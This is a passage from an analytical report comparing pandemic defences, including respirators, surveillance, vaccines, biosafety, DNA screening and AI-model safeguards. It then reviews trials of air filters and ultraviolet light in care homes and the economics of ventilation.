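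The value of an early warning depends on what people can do with it. The goal in the four-pillars proposal is for a new pathogen to be widely recognised when about 0.1 percent of the population has caught it. If the number infected then doubles every three days, it reaches half the population after about nine doublings, or 27 days. That is enough time to hand out existing respirators, but not to design and manufacture a vaccine.

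In ordinary years, surveillance could help hospitals prepare for flu and health agencies track new variants. Targeted tests of the same sewage can provide much of this information more cheaply, so these benefits alone probably don't cover the cost of sequencing everything. For level 2, an initial programme would cost less than $100 million a year, according to the four-pillars proposal. With a pandemic every 33 years, it would break even if each warning prevented about $3.3 billion in losses, equivalent to roughly 400 deaths at Righetti's valuation.

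Surveillance can plausibly pass at that level, though less certainly than respirators, because detection prevents no infections until somebody responds. A metagenomic programme that often flagged harmless microbes as threats could also lose officials' trust, as BioWatch did. The largest programmes are also designed to find pathogens that spread widely without symptoms, so a government worried only about another flu or coronavirus might be content with a smaller one.

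### Rapid vaccine platforms

A vaccine platform is a method of making vaccines that manufacturers can reuse for different diseases. With messenger RNA vaccines, for example, they keep most of the production process and change the genetic instructions. Each vaccine must still match its pathogen, so the approach works only if scientists can identify the pathogen and find a part of it that the immune system can target to give lasting protection. After four decades of work, they have not found such a part of HIV.

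The other limitation is time. Gopal and colleagues calculate that developing Covid-19 vaccines and delivering them to a billion people took 586 days. The United States aims to make a vaccine widely available to residents within 130 days of sequencing a new pathogen. But Covid-19's Omicron variant infected about a quarter of North Americans and half of Europeans within 100 days of its sequencing, so a vaccine that met this target would still come too late for many people in an outbreak that spread as fast.

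A late vaccine can still save many lives. Gopal and colleagues cite an estimate that vaccines prevented 20 million deaths from Covid-19 in 2021, although they conclude that nations can't rely on medical defences in a severe pandemic. That conclusion applies to the first months of the fastest outbreaks. In a slower pandemic, or for people whom other measures had protected until then, a vaccine that arrived after 130 days could provide most of the protection.

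The level depends on the kind of vaccine capacity a funder buys. A factory that makes seasonal vaccines every year and can switch production in an emergency may pass level 1 on its ordinary sales and the illness its vaccines prevent. Spare capacity that stands idle, like the permanent programme Coller proposes, has little benefit outside an emergency, but a moderate amount probably passes level 2, given how much harm Covid-19 vaccines prevented.

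### Laboratory biosafety

Biosafety covers the equipment, training and rules that stop organisms in a laboratory from infecting staff or escaping. A sealed cabinet can contain almost any organism, so biosafety doesn't require knowing which one might cause the next pandemic. But it can prevent only outbreaks that start in laboratories, and it depends on laboratories following the rules. It does nothing about a virus that jumps from a bat to a farmer, or about a pathogen that has already escaped.

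Serious failures have happened in government programmes with strong reasons to be careful. In 1979 anthrax killed dozens of people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Later investigations traced the outbreak to an accidental release from a military weapons programme, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. The United States Defense Department sent live anthrax bacteria to laboratories in several states and other countries for years, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology*. Anthrax rarely passes from person to person, so neither failure could have started a pandemic, but a similar mistake with a contagious virus might start one.

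In ordinary years, biosafety prevents staff infections and work lost when a laboratory has to close. Cheap measures such as training and incident reports may pass level 1 on these benefits alone. Expensive measures can pass only if the benefit of preventing accidental pandemics is also counted.

Published estimates of the national cost of better biosafety are scarce, so this calculation assumes a programme that costs $1 billion a year. Covid-19 had killed perhaps 20 million people by the end of 2022, by Gopal and colleagues' count. If each death is valued at only $1 million, an accident on that scale would cost $20 trillion. The programme would break even if it reduced the yearly chance of such an accident by 1 in 20,000. If that chance started at 1 in 1,000, the programme would have to prevent one in twenty of these accidents. This seems achievable and suggests that biosafety can pass level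 2, although the calculation counts deaths everywhere and a national government may count only deaths in its own country.

### DNA-synthesis screening and safeguards on AI models

Some biosecurity measures try to stop people from obtaining a dangerous pathogen. Esvelt's *Delay, Detect, Defend* describes a strategy of delaying the development and misuse of pandemic agents, detecting threats, and preventing nearly all infections. Screening DNA orders and putting safeguards on AI models both belong to the delay part of that strategy.

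When a company that makes synthetic DNA screens an order, it compares the order with known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a worrying match, it looks into the customer and the intended use before deciding whether to fill the order. Gammack, writing from a supplier's point of view in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, warns that screening becomes less reliable when a design doesn't resemble anything known. Screening is therefore not agent-agnostic, and suppliers have to keep updating it. They did so in 2025, when researchers found that some AI-redesigned proteins could escape detection. According to Hindustan Times, companies had sent out fixes before the researchers published.

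American policy on screening has changed several times. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces it from voluntary guidance in 2010 to a rule that made screening a condition of federal research funding, and then to an executive order in 2025 that cancelled the rule. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a replacement. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by two biosecurity specialists at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation, sets out its main terms:

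- Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, only from certified suppliers.
- Suppliers must screen orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, check who their customers are, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.
- Benchtop machines must refuse any job that verified screening software has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.
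- A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding at once and remain ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. NIST's work depends on available funding. NTI wants Congress to extend screening to every supplier. Leaders of several AI companies have also asked for a legal requirement, in an open letter that The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reports. They call screening one of the most effective and least restrictive measures available.

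Screening is still not a no-regret measure. It does not prevent everyday illnesses such as colds, and Gammack acknowledges that it is expensive to operate and delays some orders. NIST's *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences* describes the risk as "unintentional or deliberate misuse", so screening may also catch a few dangerous mistakes, but it is mostly useful for stopping attacks. It therefore probably passes only at level 3, though it would have some value even if AI provided no uplift.

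The value of safeguards on AI models, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests, depends more directly on uplift. If a model gives an attacker no real help, its biological safeguards have nothing to prevent. These safeguards are level 3 measures because they address only the part of the attack risk that AI adds.

Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University considers screening necessary but only one tool among many. Gronvall wants more money for vaccines, hospital readiness and other preparations for a pandemic, whether natural or caused by people (reported in 王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese news article on new US rules for synthetic DNA).

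### Threats that strain even broad defences

Two groups of researchers have described pandemic scenarios meant to expose weak points in existing defences. Patel and colleagues at RAND examine fast, silent and saturating scenarios. Gopal and colleagues describe a "Wildfire" pandemic, which resembles RAND's fast scenario, and a "Stealth" pandemic, which resembles the silent one. This similarity is not independent confirmation, because the RAND team credits Kevin Esvelt, one of Gopal's co-authors, with describing the categories of threat. Patel and colleagues also say their work is neither precise nor conclusive.

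In the fast scenario, a lethal respiratory pathogen spreads from person to person before medical defences are ready. RAND proposes respirators for vital workers and cleaner air where they work. In Gopal and colleagues' Wildfire version, society could also collapse. A lockdown works only while workers keep supplying food, water and power. If too many of them die or stay at home, other people have to go out and the disease spreads faster. This could happen even when the risk of infection is low, because frightened workers may refuse to come in. Stockpiled respirators must therefore be good enough for workers to trust them with their lives, which is a higher standard than reducing the average number of infections.

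Gopal and colleagues say that rapid vaccines and N95 masks will "reliably fail" against these threats. This is partly true by definition for Wildfire, which they define as contagious enough to infect most essential workers who take the precautions now available. It doesn't follow that N95s would fail in a pandemic that was worse than Covid-19 but less contagious than Wildfire.

In the silent scenario, the pathogen infects much of the population before people show symptoms, and in the Stealth version serious illness comes years later. Nobody wears a respirator or starts work on a vaccine, because nobody knows there is a reason to. Surveillance becomes essential, but it may not be enough. Gopal and colleagues doubt that governments would take costly action while nobody was in hospital and only scientists were worried. An air filter already running in a school to reduce colds would give some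 protection before anyone raised the alarm.

RAND's saturating scenario, in which the pathogen grows and persists in the environment as well as in people, is the hardest test of the claim that these defences work against any pathogen. Filtering what infected people breathe out would no longer remove the main source, and a worker who takes off a respirator to eat at home may inhale the pathogen there. Opening a window normally dilutes what an infected person exhales, but it would bring the pathogen in if the outdoor air were contaminated. Filtering indoor air would still help, although an ordinary room filter can't remove the pathogen as fast as large leaks let it in.

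For this scenario, Patel and colleagues consider suits that enclose the whole body and shelters that keep filtered air at higher pressure than the air outside, so that air leaks out rather than in. They mainly recommend building prototypes and answering basic questions about how well such protection works. They don't yet recommend a national stockpile of suits or shelters.

All three RAND scenarios combine a nearly worst-case pathogen with a nearly best-case response, in which officials act quickly and most people comply. This is a reasonable way to test whether a defence could work at all. But the equipment estimates may be too low for a real country, where some shipments would arrive late and some people would refuse to wear a respirator.

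A defence large enough for these scenarios may meet a different level of the three-level test than a smaller version would. Gopal and colleagues accept that nature could in principle produce a Wildfire or Stealth pathogen, but consider deliberate releases and accidents in state weapons programmes more probable sources. Natural pandemics could justify the first few million respirators, while the last few million might be useful only in an attack. A funder should apply the test to each addition to a stockpile, because the final purchase can have a poor return even when the average return is good.

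### Why an adversary makes the problem harder

An attacker can study a country's defences and choose a threat that they handle badly, whereas a natural virus evolves independently of those defences. Gopal and colleagues similarly argue that intelligent adversaries can find and combine weaknesses in ways that nature is extremely unlikely to match.

An agent-agnostic defence can be much less effective against a deliberate attack than against natural outbreaks. Suppose a defence prevents 80 percent of the harm from airborne pathogens and none of the harm from others. If nine out of ten serious natural outbreaks are airborne and all do similar damage, it prevents 72 percent of the harm from natural outbreaks on average. But an attacker who knows about the defence and can use either kind of pathogen will choose one that isn't airborne, and the defence will prevent none of the harm.

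Few attackers can choose so freely. The lone attackers in Righetti's model struggle to make even one virus, and an attacker may not know how well a country's defences work. Protection against most attackers would be between zero and 72 percent. A state weapons programme, with more money and expertise, might get closer to the worst case.

Defences can also succeed by making an attacker switch to a less dangerous pathogen. The anthrax letters of 2001 infected 22 people, and cleaning the affected postal buildings cost more than $200 million, according to Hindustan Times, but anthrax in an envelope cannot cause a pandemic. If better defences against airborne disease led an attacker to use something like anthrax instead of a contagious virus, they would prevent most of the possible harm. The outcome would be worse if the attacker turned to diseases of crops or livestock, which can disrupt food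 supplies and which office air filters don't stop.

An attacker has fewer ways around a defence that blocks a route of transmission than around one that must match a particular pathogen. A vaccine may fail if the attacker uses a virus it doesn't target, but to get round an air filter, the attacker must find another way to reach people. This is the best reason to think that cleaner air and respirators would protect against both natural and deliberate outbreaks. They may not protect equally well against both, so a funder should not use effectiveness figures from natural pandemics without adjustment to estimate the benefit against attacks.

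### The defences compared

The levels in this table are the author's judgements and apply to moderate purchases. A very large programme could belong at a later level.

| Defence | Breadth | Ordinary benefit | Earliest level plausibly met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaner indoor air | Any pathogen that spreads through shared indoor air | Potentially large: fewer colds, less flu | Level 1, if trials and costs support it |
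| Respirator stockpile | Any pathogen that enters through the airways, if people wear respirators | Small: some industrial use | Level 2 |
| Metagenomic surveillance | Any pathogen with DNA or RNA that reaches the samples | Modest: better tracking of known diseases | Level 2, if governments act on warnings |
| Rapid vaccine platform | Reusable method, but each vaccine must match its target | Large if the factory makes seasonal vaccines, small if it stands idle | Level 1 for a factory in regular use, level 2 for idle capacity |
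| Laboratory biosafety | Almost any organism in a laboratory, but only accidental releases | Small to modest: fewer staff infections and closures | Level 1 for cheap measures, level 2 for expensive ones |
| DNA-synthesis screening | Mostly known threats that require bought DNA | Almost none | Level 3 |
| Safeguards on AI models | Only misuse that relies on the protected model | Almost none | Level 3, and dependent on AI uplift |

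## Does cleaner indoor air prevent infections?

Whether cleaner indoor air is a no-regret measure depends first on how much everyday illness it prevents. Laboratory tests leave little doubt that filters trap airborne viruses and that ultraviolet light inactivates them. It is much less certain that using this equipment reduces illness. Three research teams have published randomised trials in care homes since 2024, and none found a statistically significant reduction in infections in its main analysis. But all three teams designed their trials to detect a 50% reduction, and a realistic calculation predicts a much smaller one.

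### How the equipment works

Ventilation replaces indoor air with outdoor air, through open windows or with fans and ducts. It dilutes every airborne pathogen, but in cold or hot weather the incoming air needs heating or cooling. People therefore tend to shut windows in winter, when respiratory infections are most common.

A filter cleans air that is already in the room. Hunter and Brainard (2026), in *Air filters don’t stop you catching infectious respiratory diseases, landmark study indicates*, explain that manufacturers design high-efficiency (HEPA) filters to remove more than 99.9 percent of very small particles. That percentage applies only to air that passes through the filter, so a machine's protection depends mostly on how much air its fan moves. Manufacturers state this as a clean air delivery rate in cubic metres per hour. Running the fan more slowly reduces noise and draught but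 cleans less air.

Germicidal ultraviolet light damages a pathogen's genetic material so that it can no longer infect anyone. The usual wavelength, 254 nanometres, can hurt people's eyes and skin, so installers keep the light away from them. In an upper-room system, lamps shine across the space just below the ceiling, and ordinary air currents carry pathogens up into the light. Other systems put the lamp in a box and use a fan to blow air past it.

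Far-UVC has a shorter wavelength, usually 222 nanometres. It barely penetrates the outer layers of the skin and eye, so it can shine directly into the part of the room where people sit. It could therefore inactivate a virus in the air between two people who are talking, which upper-room lamps and ordinary filters mostly cannot do. But the lamps produce some ozone, and there is less experience with their long-term use around people.

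### Putting different machines on one scale

Equivalent air changes per hour make these technologies comparable. For ventilation and filters, an engineer divides the clean air they supply each hour by the volume of the room. For ultraviolet light, the engineer estimates how fast it inactivates airborne pathogens, then finds the number of air changes that would remove them equally fast. The three can then be added together:

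Equivalent air changes per hour = (ventilation + filtered air) ÷ room volume + ultraviolet inactivation rate

Each hour, a classroom of 200 cubic metres might get 400 cubic metres of outdoor air and 400 of filtered air, which makes four air changes. If an ultraviolet lamp adds the equivalent of two more, the total is six.

Clean air mixes with the air already in the room, so one air change replaces only part of it. If no one adds more virus, about 37 percent of the original particles remain after an hour at one air change per hour, 14 percent at two and 0.2 percent at six.

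A laboratory demonstration can be a poor guide to an ordinary room. *High-Efficiency Particulate Air Filters to Prevent Winter Respiratory Infections in Care Homes* (Hay, Brierley and colleagues, 2026) cites a manufacturer's test in which a HEPA filter removed more than 99 percent of virus particles from a room-sized chamber in 20 minutes. In well-mixed air, that takes about 14 air changes an hour. People seldom run a filter at that rate in a room where they want to sleep or talk.

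The scale is less exact for ultraviolet light than for filters because some pathogens withstand ultraviolet light better than others. The same lamp may be worth more air changes against one virus than against another. If a completely new virus appeared, engineers would already know a filter's rating but could only roughly estimate a lamp's.

### The Wells-Riley model

The Wells-Riley model estimates how much cleaner air reduces the risk of infection. According to Hay and colleagues, researchers developed it to assess the spread of measles. Its formula is:

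P = 1 − exp(−Iqpt/Q)

- P is the probability that a susceptible person in the room becomes infected.
- I is the number of infectious people in the room.
- q is the number of infectious doses, or "quanta", that each of them releases per hour.
- p is the volume of air that each person breathes per hour, in cubic metres.
- t is the time they spend in the room, in hours.
- Q is the supply of pathogen-free air, in cubic metres per hour. It equals the room's volume multiplied by its equivalent air changes per hour.

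A quantum is the average inhaled dose that would infect about 63 percent of a group. In the formula, Iq/Q is the concentration of quanta in the air and pt is the volume of air a person breathes, so their product, Iqpt/Q, is the average number of quanta that person inhales.

Suppose one infectious pupil sits in a classroom of 200 cubic metres for 6 hours and releases 10 quanta an hour, while the other pupils each breathe 0.5 cubic metres of air an hour. At two air changes an hour, the room receives 400 cubic metres of clean air an hour and each pupil inhales an average of 0.075 quanta, so each pupil's risk of infection is about 7.2 percent. At six air changes, the room receives 1,200 cubic metres an hour and the risk is about 2.5 percent, or 66 percent lower. With 25 susceptible pupils, the expected number of new infections falls from 1.8 to 0.6.

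Further increases in ventilation bring less benefit. Going from two air changes per hour to four lowers each pupil's risk by 3.5 percentage points, but going from six to twelve lowers it by only 1.2 points. Most of the gain therefore comes from improving the worst-ventilated rooms.

Nobody knows q for a given pupil on a given day, but it has little effect on the proportional reduction in risk. If the infectious pupil released 100 quanta an hour instead of 10, the risk would be 53 percent at two air changes and 22 percent at six, still a reduction of 58 percent.

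### Why infections fall by less than the model predicts

The simple model leaves out that, even without any equipment, airborne particles settle on surfaces and viruses lose their ability to infect. If these processes had the combined effect of one extra air change an hour, the same improvement in the classroom would reduce the risk by 57 percent instead of 66.

The model also assumes that exhaled virus spreads evenly through the room. Someone sitting face to face with an infectious person breathes air containing much more virus, and a filter in the corner does little to prevent this. People also catch infections from large droplets and by touch. Hay and colleagues know of no data on how much each route contributes, so anyone calculating the total benefit has to assume a figure.

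Most people also spend their day in several places, so a pupil in a well-filtered classroom can still catch flu on the bus, at lunch or from a brother at home. And the equipment gives no protection when staff switch it off because it is noisy or they need its plug socket.

These losses multiply. Suppose a pupil would catch 40 percent of their winter infections through shared classroom air, the equipment prevents 66 percent of those while running, and it runs for 80 percent of school hours. The pupil's total infections then fall by 0.40 × 0.66 × 0.80, or 21 percent. If classroom air accounts for only 20 percent of infections, the fall is about 11 percent.

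Repeated exposure can reduce the benefit further, because someone who escapes infection on Monday may catch the same virus on Tuesday. If the pupil spent 30 days in the classroom with an infectious classmate, the chance of at least one infection would be 89 percent at two air changes and 53 percent at six. Going from two air changes to six therefore cuts the daily risk by 66 percent but the 30-day risk by only 41 percent.

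### What happened in care homes

The largest trial of cleaner air so far, AFRI-c, took place in 91 English care homes over three winters between 2021 and 2024. Hay and colleagues randomly assigned each home either to use portable HEPA filters for one winter or to carry on as usual. Homes with filters received up to five for communal rooms and up to 16 for the bedrooms of residents who agreed to have one. Staff recorded residents' symptoms every day.

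The main analysis covered 1,158 residents who had agreed to take part fully. Residents of homes with filters averaged 0.99 respiratory infections per winter, compared with 1.04 in the other homes. After adjusting for differences between homes, Hay and colleagues estimated that the infection rate was 0.92 times as high with filters, with a 95 percent interval from 0.64 to 1.33. The filters may have prevented a third of infections or none. Hay and colleagues acknowledge that the interval includes reductions that could be worth having, such as 25 percent.

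Staff in homes with filters lost fewer days to illness, but that difference too could easily have been due to chance. Some results were more striking among another 1,936 residents, none of whom received a bedroom filter from the trial. The 1,004 in homes with filters in the communal rooms took antibiotics on 43 percent fewer days than the 932 in homes without filters, and had about half as many days of fever, delirium or physical decline. Hay and colleagues think these results are probably false positives, because they compared many outcomes and a few were likely to differ by chance. That seems reasonable, since there was no clear difference in the number of respiratory infections between the same two groups.

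An earlier, smaller Australian trial used stronger filters. *Air Purifiers and Acute Respiratory Infections in Residential Aged Care* (Thottiyil Sultanmuhammed Abdul Khadar, Sim and colleagues, 2024) tested air purifiers in the bedrooms of 135 residents of three aged-care homes in New South Wales from April to October 2023. Each resident was due to have a machine with a HEPA filter for one half of the study and an identical machine without the filter for the other half. Neither the residents nor the researcher who recorded infections knew which machines had the HEPA filter.

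With the filter, 25 percent of residents caught a respiratory infection, compared with 34 percent without it. The odds ratio was 0.57 (confidence interval 0.32 to 1.04), so the result narrowly missed statistical significance. Among the 104 residents who completed both halves, the difference was slightly larger and just reached significance. But this comparison leaves out 31 people, 27 of whom had died, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison of all participants.

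The third trial, *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care* (Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues, 2025), tested ultraviolet light in four long-term care homes in South Australia. The researchers divided each home into two zones. For six weeks, they turned on the lamps in one zone's corridors, lobbies and dining areas and left the other zone's lamps off. After a two-week break, the zones swapped. The trial ran seven of these cycles over 110 weeks.

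| Trial | Equipment | Infections with and without it | Main result (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| England, 91 homes | HEPA filters in bedrooms and communal rooms | 0.99 and 1.04 per resident per winter | Rate ratio 0.92 (0.64 to 1.33) |
| New South Wales, 3 homes | HEPA filters in bedrooms | 25% and 34% of residents | Odds ratio 0.57 (0.32 to 1.04) |
| South Australia, 4 homes | Ultraviolet light in communal areas | 3.81 and 4.17 per zone per cycle | Rate ratio 0.91 (0.77 to 1.09) |

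### Where the 12.2 percent figure comes from

The primary analysis of the South Australian trial found a reduction in infections of about 9 percent, which was not statistically significant (P = 0.33). The trial is better known for a 12.2 percent reduction, which did not come from that analysis. SAHMRI's *Spotlight on technology to protect older Australians from respiratory infections*, an announcement by the research institute that ran the trial, gives the result as 12 percent.

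Shoubridge and colleagues obtained the larger figure from an analysis they added because the trial had lasted longer than planned. They estimated how fast the running total of infections grew with the lamps on and with them off. It rose by 2.29 infections a week with the lamps on and by 2.61 with them off, a statistically significant difference in their model (P = 0.004).

Both analyses use the same infections, 227 with the lamps on and 248 with them off. With counts this small, chance could move the ratio by about 18 percent in either direction, even if the infections were independent of each other. Infections in a care home come in outbreaks, so the real uncertainty is probably greater. These data seem too few to establish a 12 percent reduction with such confidence. A running total also carries early differences into later weeks, and although the model corrects for some of this, it may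 still understate the uncertainty.

In Shoubridge and Rogers (2026), *How ultraviolet light could reduce respiratory infection in aged care*, two of the trial's researchers accept that the primary result was not significant and suggest this was because there were too few infections. They still project that ultraviolet light in communal areas could prevent about 23,000 infections and 90 deaths a year across Australian aged care. The projection assumes about 90 fewer infections per 1,000 residents a year, which they link to the 12.2 percent reduction. In the trial paper, however, that figure comes from the 9 percent estimate, which is consistent with no effect.

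In a commentary quoted by Facilities Dive, a trade publication for building managers, Harvard medical researcher Michael Klompas calls air cleaning an enticing option but says the data so far show a limited impact on infections.

### The trials were too small for a modest effect

All three teams planned their studies to detect a 50 percent reduction in infections. Hay and colleagues chose that target because the members of the public who advised them considered it clinically important. A reduction that large is hard to achieve with equipment that can act on only some routes of infection in some rooms. Detecting a 20 percent reduction with the same confidence would take nearly ten times as much data.

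Averaging the two rate ratios from England and South Australia, with more weight on the more precise one, gives a rough combined estimate of 0.91, with an interval from about 0.78 to 1.07. This combines filters with ultraviolet light and leaves out the New South Wales trial, which measured a different kind of ratio. But it suggests that equipment like this, used as these homes used it, is unlikely to prevent much more than a fifth of residents' infections and may prevent none. Whether a 10 percent reduction would be worth buying depends on what the equipment costs and how much harm an infection does.

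### Schools and far-UVC

Cleaner air could have a larger or smaller effect in schools than in care homes. Care home residents are in the building all day, and staff help many of them wash, dress and eat at close range. Pupils share classroom air for hours but go home in the afternoon.

The best-known evidence from schools is an observational study by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) of elementary schools in Georgia during the Covid-19 pandemic. According to *Lessons from the HEPA Filter RCT in JAMA-IM*, a post in the medical newsletter Sensible Medicine, the CDC reported less spread of Covid-19 in schools with HEPA filters. But the schools had chosen their own precautions, so those that bought filters may also have been richer or less crowded, or their families may have been more careful to keep sick children at home. Researchers can adjust for differences they have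 measured, but a school's general caution is hard to measure. The study is therefore a reason to run a randomised trial in schools, which could test whether the filters themselves reduce infections.

Randomised evidence on far-UVC would be especially useful because its light also reaches the air between people. *Preventing Respiratory Viral Illness Invisibly (PRiVII)* (Nix, Meeker and colleagues, 2024) sets out the plan for a trial of far-UVC in Canadian long-term care homes. *Efficacy of ultraviolet germicidal irradiation (UVGI) devices* (Cornille, Luneau and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which nursing homes in France will alternate between periods with and without ultraviolet devices.

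### Did the filters fail, or did they clean too little air?

In the University of Bristol's *Portable air filters don't cut infection rates in care homes*, Alastair Hay, who led the English trial, says it has "clearly shown" that HEPA filters do not prevent respiratory infections in older people's care homes. The data do not support so strong a claim, because the trial could not rule out a reduction of a third. But Ruth Kipping, another of the trial's researchers, says other settings and age groups need further study before anyone can call portable filters universally ineffective.

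Hay argues more convincingly that the trial shows what happens when real care homes use filters. A more powerful machine might work in principle, but residents have to live with it. Hay and colleagues chose fan speeds together with residents, managers and the manufacturer, and doubt that homes would have accepted more filters or the extra noise and cold air of stronger ones. In *Implementation and acceptability of high efficiency particulate air filters*, a companion study based on interviews and questionnaires, Rees, Kipping and colleagues (2026) report that residents did complain of draughts. Many of the residents they interviewed were not very worried about infections and cared more about comfort and kind staff.

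Hay and colleagues also cite two earlier reviews, which they say concluded that portable filters do not reduce infections in homes and offices. But the companion study, which shares several authors with the trial, describes the earlier position as "an absence of evidence" about whether filters prevent illness. The difference matters because a lack of good studies is no reason to expect a filter to fail.

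Critics think the filters were too weak. In *Can air purifiers prevent flu and COVID-19 in nursing homes?*, an article from CIDRAP, an infectious disease research centre at the University of Minnesota, Joseph Allen of Harvard and Linsey Marr of Virginia Tech each estimate that the filters supplied only one or two air changes an hour, while the CDC recommends five. Each bedroom filter delivered 60 cubic metres an hour on its quietest setting, which is 1.2 air changes an hour in a bedroom of 50 cubic metres, the average size in the New South Wales trial. The machines in that trial supplied at least eight air changes an hour, or three in sleep mode.

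Weak filters don't fully explain the result, however. The CDC's figure of five includes ventilation, and even a small filter can make a large difference in a poorly ventilated room. Adding 1.5 air changes an hour would cut the risk from shared air by about 60 percent in a room that has one, and by about a third in a room that has three. If shared air in the filtered rooms caused 40 percent of residents' infections, total infections would fall by 24 percent in the first case and 13 percent in the second. The English trial was too imprecise to distinguish either figure from zero, and nobody measured how well ventilated the rooms were.

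Some critics also suspect that the filters were often switched off, but staff reported that the typical bedroom filter was in use on 97 percent of days. CIDRAP reports that the trial paper acknowledged "low intervention adherence", which Marr takes to mean that many filters were not running. In the paper, however, low adherence is one of six possible explanations that Hay and colleagues consider, and they argue against it. Allen points out that the team counted a filter as used properly if it was on at only a fifth of checks, but the 97 percent figure suggests that most homes far exceeded that threshold.

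The adherence figures are less reliable because staff recorded them only once a day and no researcher visited to check. A filter that was on at the daily check could have been off for hours afterwards. In Rees and colleagues' interviews, staff described cleaners pressing buttons by accident, colleagues unplugging filters to use the socket, and a resident with dementia who kept turning one off to save electricity. Rees and colleagues still conclude that poor adherence does not explain the result.

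The location of the equipment may matter as much as its strength. A resident alone in a single bedroom breathes air that nobody else has contaminated, so a bedroom filter helps mainly when an infectious carer or visitor comes in, and that person is often within arm's reach. This may have limited the benefit of the New South Wales filters, which were strong but only in bedrooms. The ultraviolet lamps in South Australia covered communal areas but no bedrooms, and residents and staff could move freely between zones with and without active lamps. The English trial covered both bedrooms and communal areas, but its filters were weak. None of the three trials thoroughly cleaned the air everywhere that residents met other people.

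Pandemic precautions may also have reduced the number of infections left for the equipment to prevent. In New South Wales, staff and visitors had to wear masks and test negative for Covid-19 throughout the trial. This explanation is weaker for England, where about two-thirds of the data came from the third winter, after most of the extra precautions had ended.

The way staff recorded illness could also have hidden a small effect. Most of the English staff whom Rees and colleagues interviewed took residents' symptoms from shift handovers or care records, which could miss a mild cold. If staff missed as many colds in both groups, the comparison would still be fair but less precise. Staff also knew whether their home had filters. Those who believed the filters worked might have reported fewer infections, but that would have exaggerated the filters' effect, not hidden it.

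### What measurements could settle the dispute

Measuring the air is the simplest way to choose between these explanations. If a filter is running but the number of fine particles in the room hardly falls, the filter is too weak for the room. If the air becomes much cleaner but people fall ill just as often, they are probably catching infections at close range, by touch or somewhere else.

None of the three teams reported such measurements. Hay and colleagues write that monitors for carbon dioxide or fine particles would have helped, but they thought the extra work was unrealistic for overstretched homes. The New South Wales researchers recorded room sizes and how residents spent their days, which help estimate exposure, but they did not sample the air. Shoubridge and colleagues had planned to test air and surface samples for viruses, but pandemic rules kept them out of the homes.

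Whether the filters were too weak or the infections spread in other ways, a care home manager has little reason to expect a large benefit from the same quiet portable filters on the same settings. The dispute matters more to a funder considering stronger equipment or systems that cover a whole building. These could prevent infections if the English filters failed only because they cleaned too little air.

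A larger trial in and around Melbourne should provide better evidence. Its Australian New Zealand Clinical Trials Registry (ANZCTR) entry, *Effectiveness of germicidal ultraviolet Light in an Upper room Configuration* (2024), describes a plan to install upper-room ultraviolet lamps in the communal rooms of 30 care homes and compare those homes with 30 that have no lamps. According to the Victorian Department of Health's *ELUCIDAR study*, the trial began in November 2024 and has been extended by a year, which would take it to November 2026.

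The Melbourne trial avoids several weaknesses of the earlier ones. Its main outcome is Covid-19 confirmed by a test, so symptoms with other causes don't count. Remote monitoring shows whether the lamps are on, and every 12 weeks an installer measures whether the ultraviolet light near the ceiling is strong enough. The organisers also plan to record each home's ventilation and any use of portable filters. They calculated that 60 homes would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a 28 percent reduction in infections, a much more realistic target than 50 percent.

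If Covid-19 falls by a quarter or more in the homes with lamps, that would be strong evidence that shared air in communal rooms causes a substantial part of the spread. If it doesn't fall, lamps that were off or too dim will be a less convincing explanation. But residents may have caught Covid-19 in their bedrooms or at close range, or the air may have circulated too slowly between the people and the lamps. The registry entry lists no measurements of virus in the air that residents breathe, so the trial may not be able to distinguish between these explanations.

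The trial would probably also miss a 10 percent reduction, even after its extension. A second year adds infections but no new homes, and because outbreaks vary so much between homes, following the same ones for longer improves precision only to a limited extent.

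## Does cleaner indoor air pay for itself in years without a pandemic?

Cleaner indoor air could pay for itself even if it prevents only a small share of infections, provided the equipment is cheap or has other benefits. The care home trials are compatible with a reduction in infections of about a tenth, and also with none. But level 1 of the three-level test counts every ordinary benefit, not only fewer infections. On the figures published so far, ventilation in British schools and hospitals roughly breaks even when seasonal flu is the only illness counted. Ventilation in offices passes the test only if fresh air helps people work. Classroom purifiers would cover their cost if they prevented even a small amount of absence, but no trial has been large enough to detect such a small effect.

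### What ventilation could save in Britain

The most detailed national analysis is *Infection Resilient Environments* (Hanson, Ostermeijer and colleagues, 2022), written for the Royal Academy of Engineering by economists at the consultancy NERA. It estimated what influenza will cost the United Kingdom over 60 years, how much of that cost better ventilation would prevent, and what the ventilation would cost.

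Hanson and colleagues put the expected cost of influenza at £23 billion a year, about 1 percent of UK output in 2020. Seasonal flu accounts for £8 billion of this and pandemics for £15 billion, or 64 percent. The pandemic figure is an average across years with and without a pandemic. They estimate that a severe pandemic would cost about £1.3 trillion and has a 1.6 percent chance of starting in any year. Their costs include illness, death, depression, lost schooling, hospital care and the economic damage from lockdowns.

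The estimated benefit of ventilation rests on three assumptions: half of buildings need better ventilation, about half of infections spread through aerosols (small particles that stay in the air), and raising the outdoor air supply from 2 to 10 litres per second per person prevents half of those airborne infections. Multiplying the three halves gives an eighth, and an eighth of £23 billion is about £3 billion a year.

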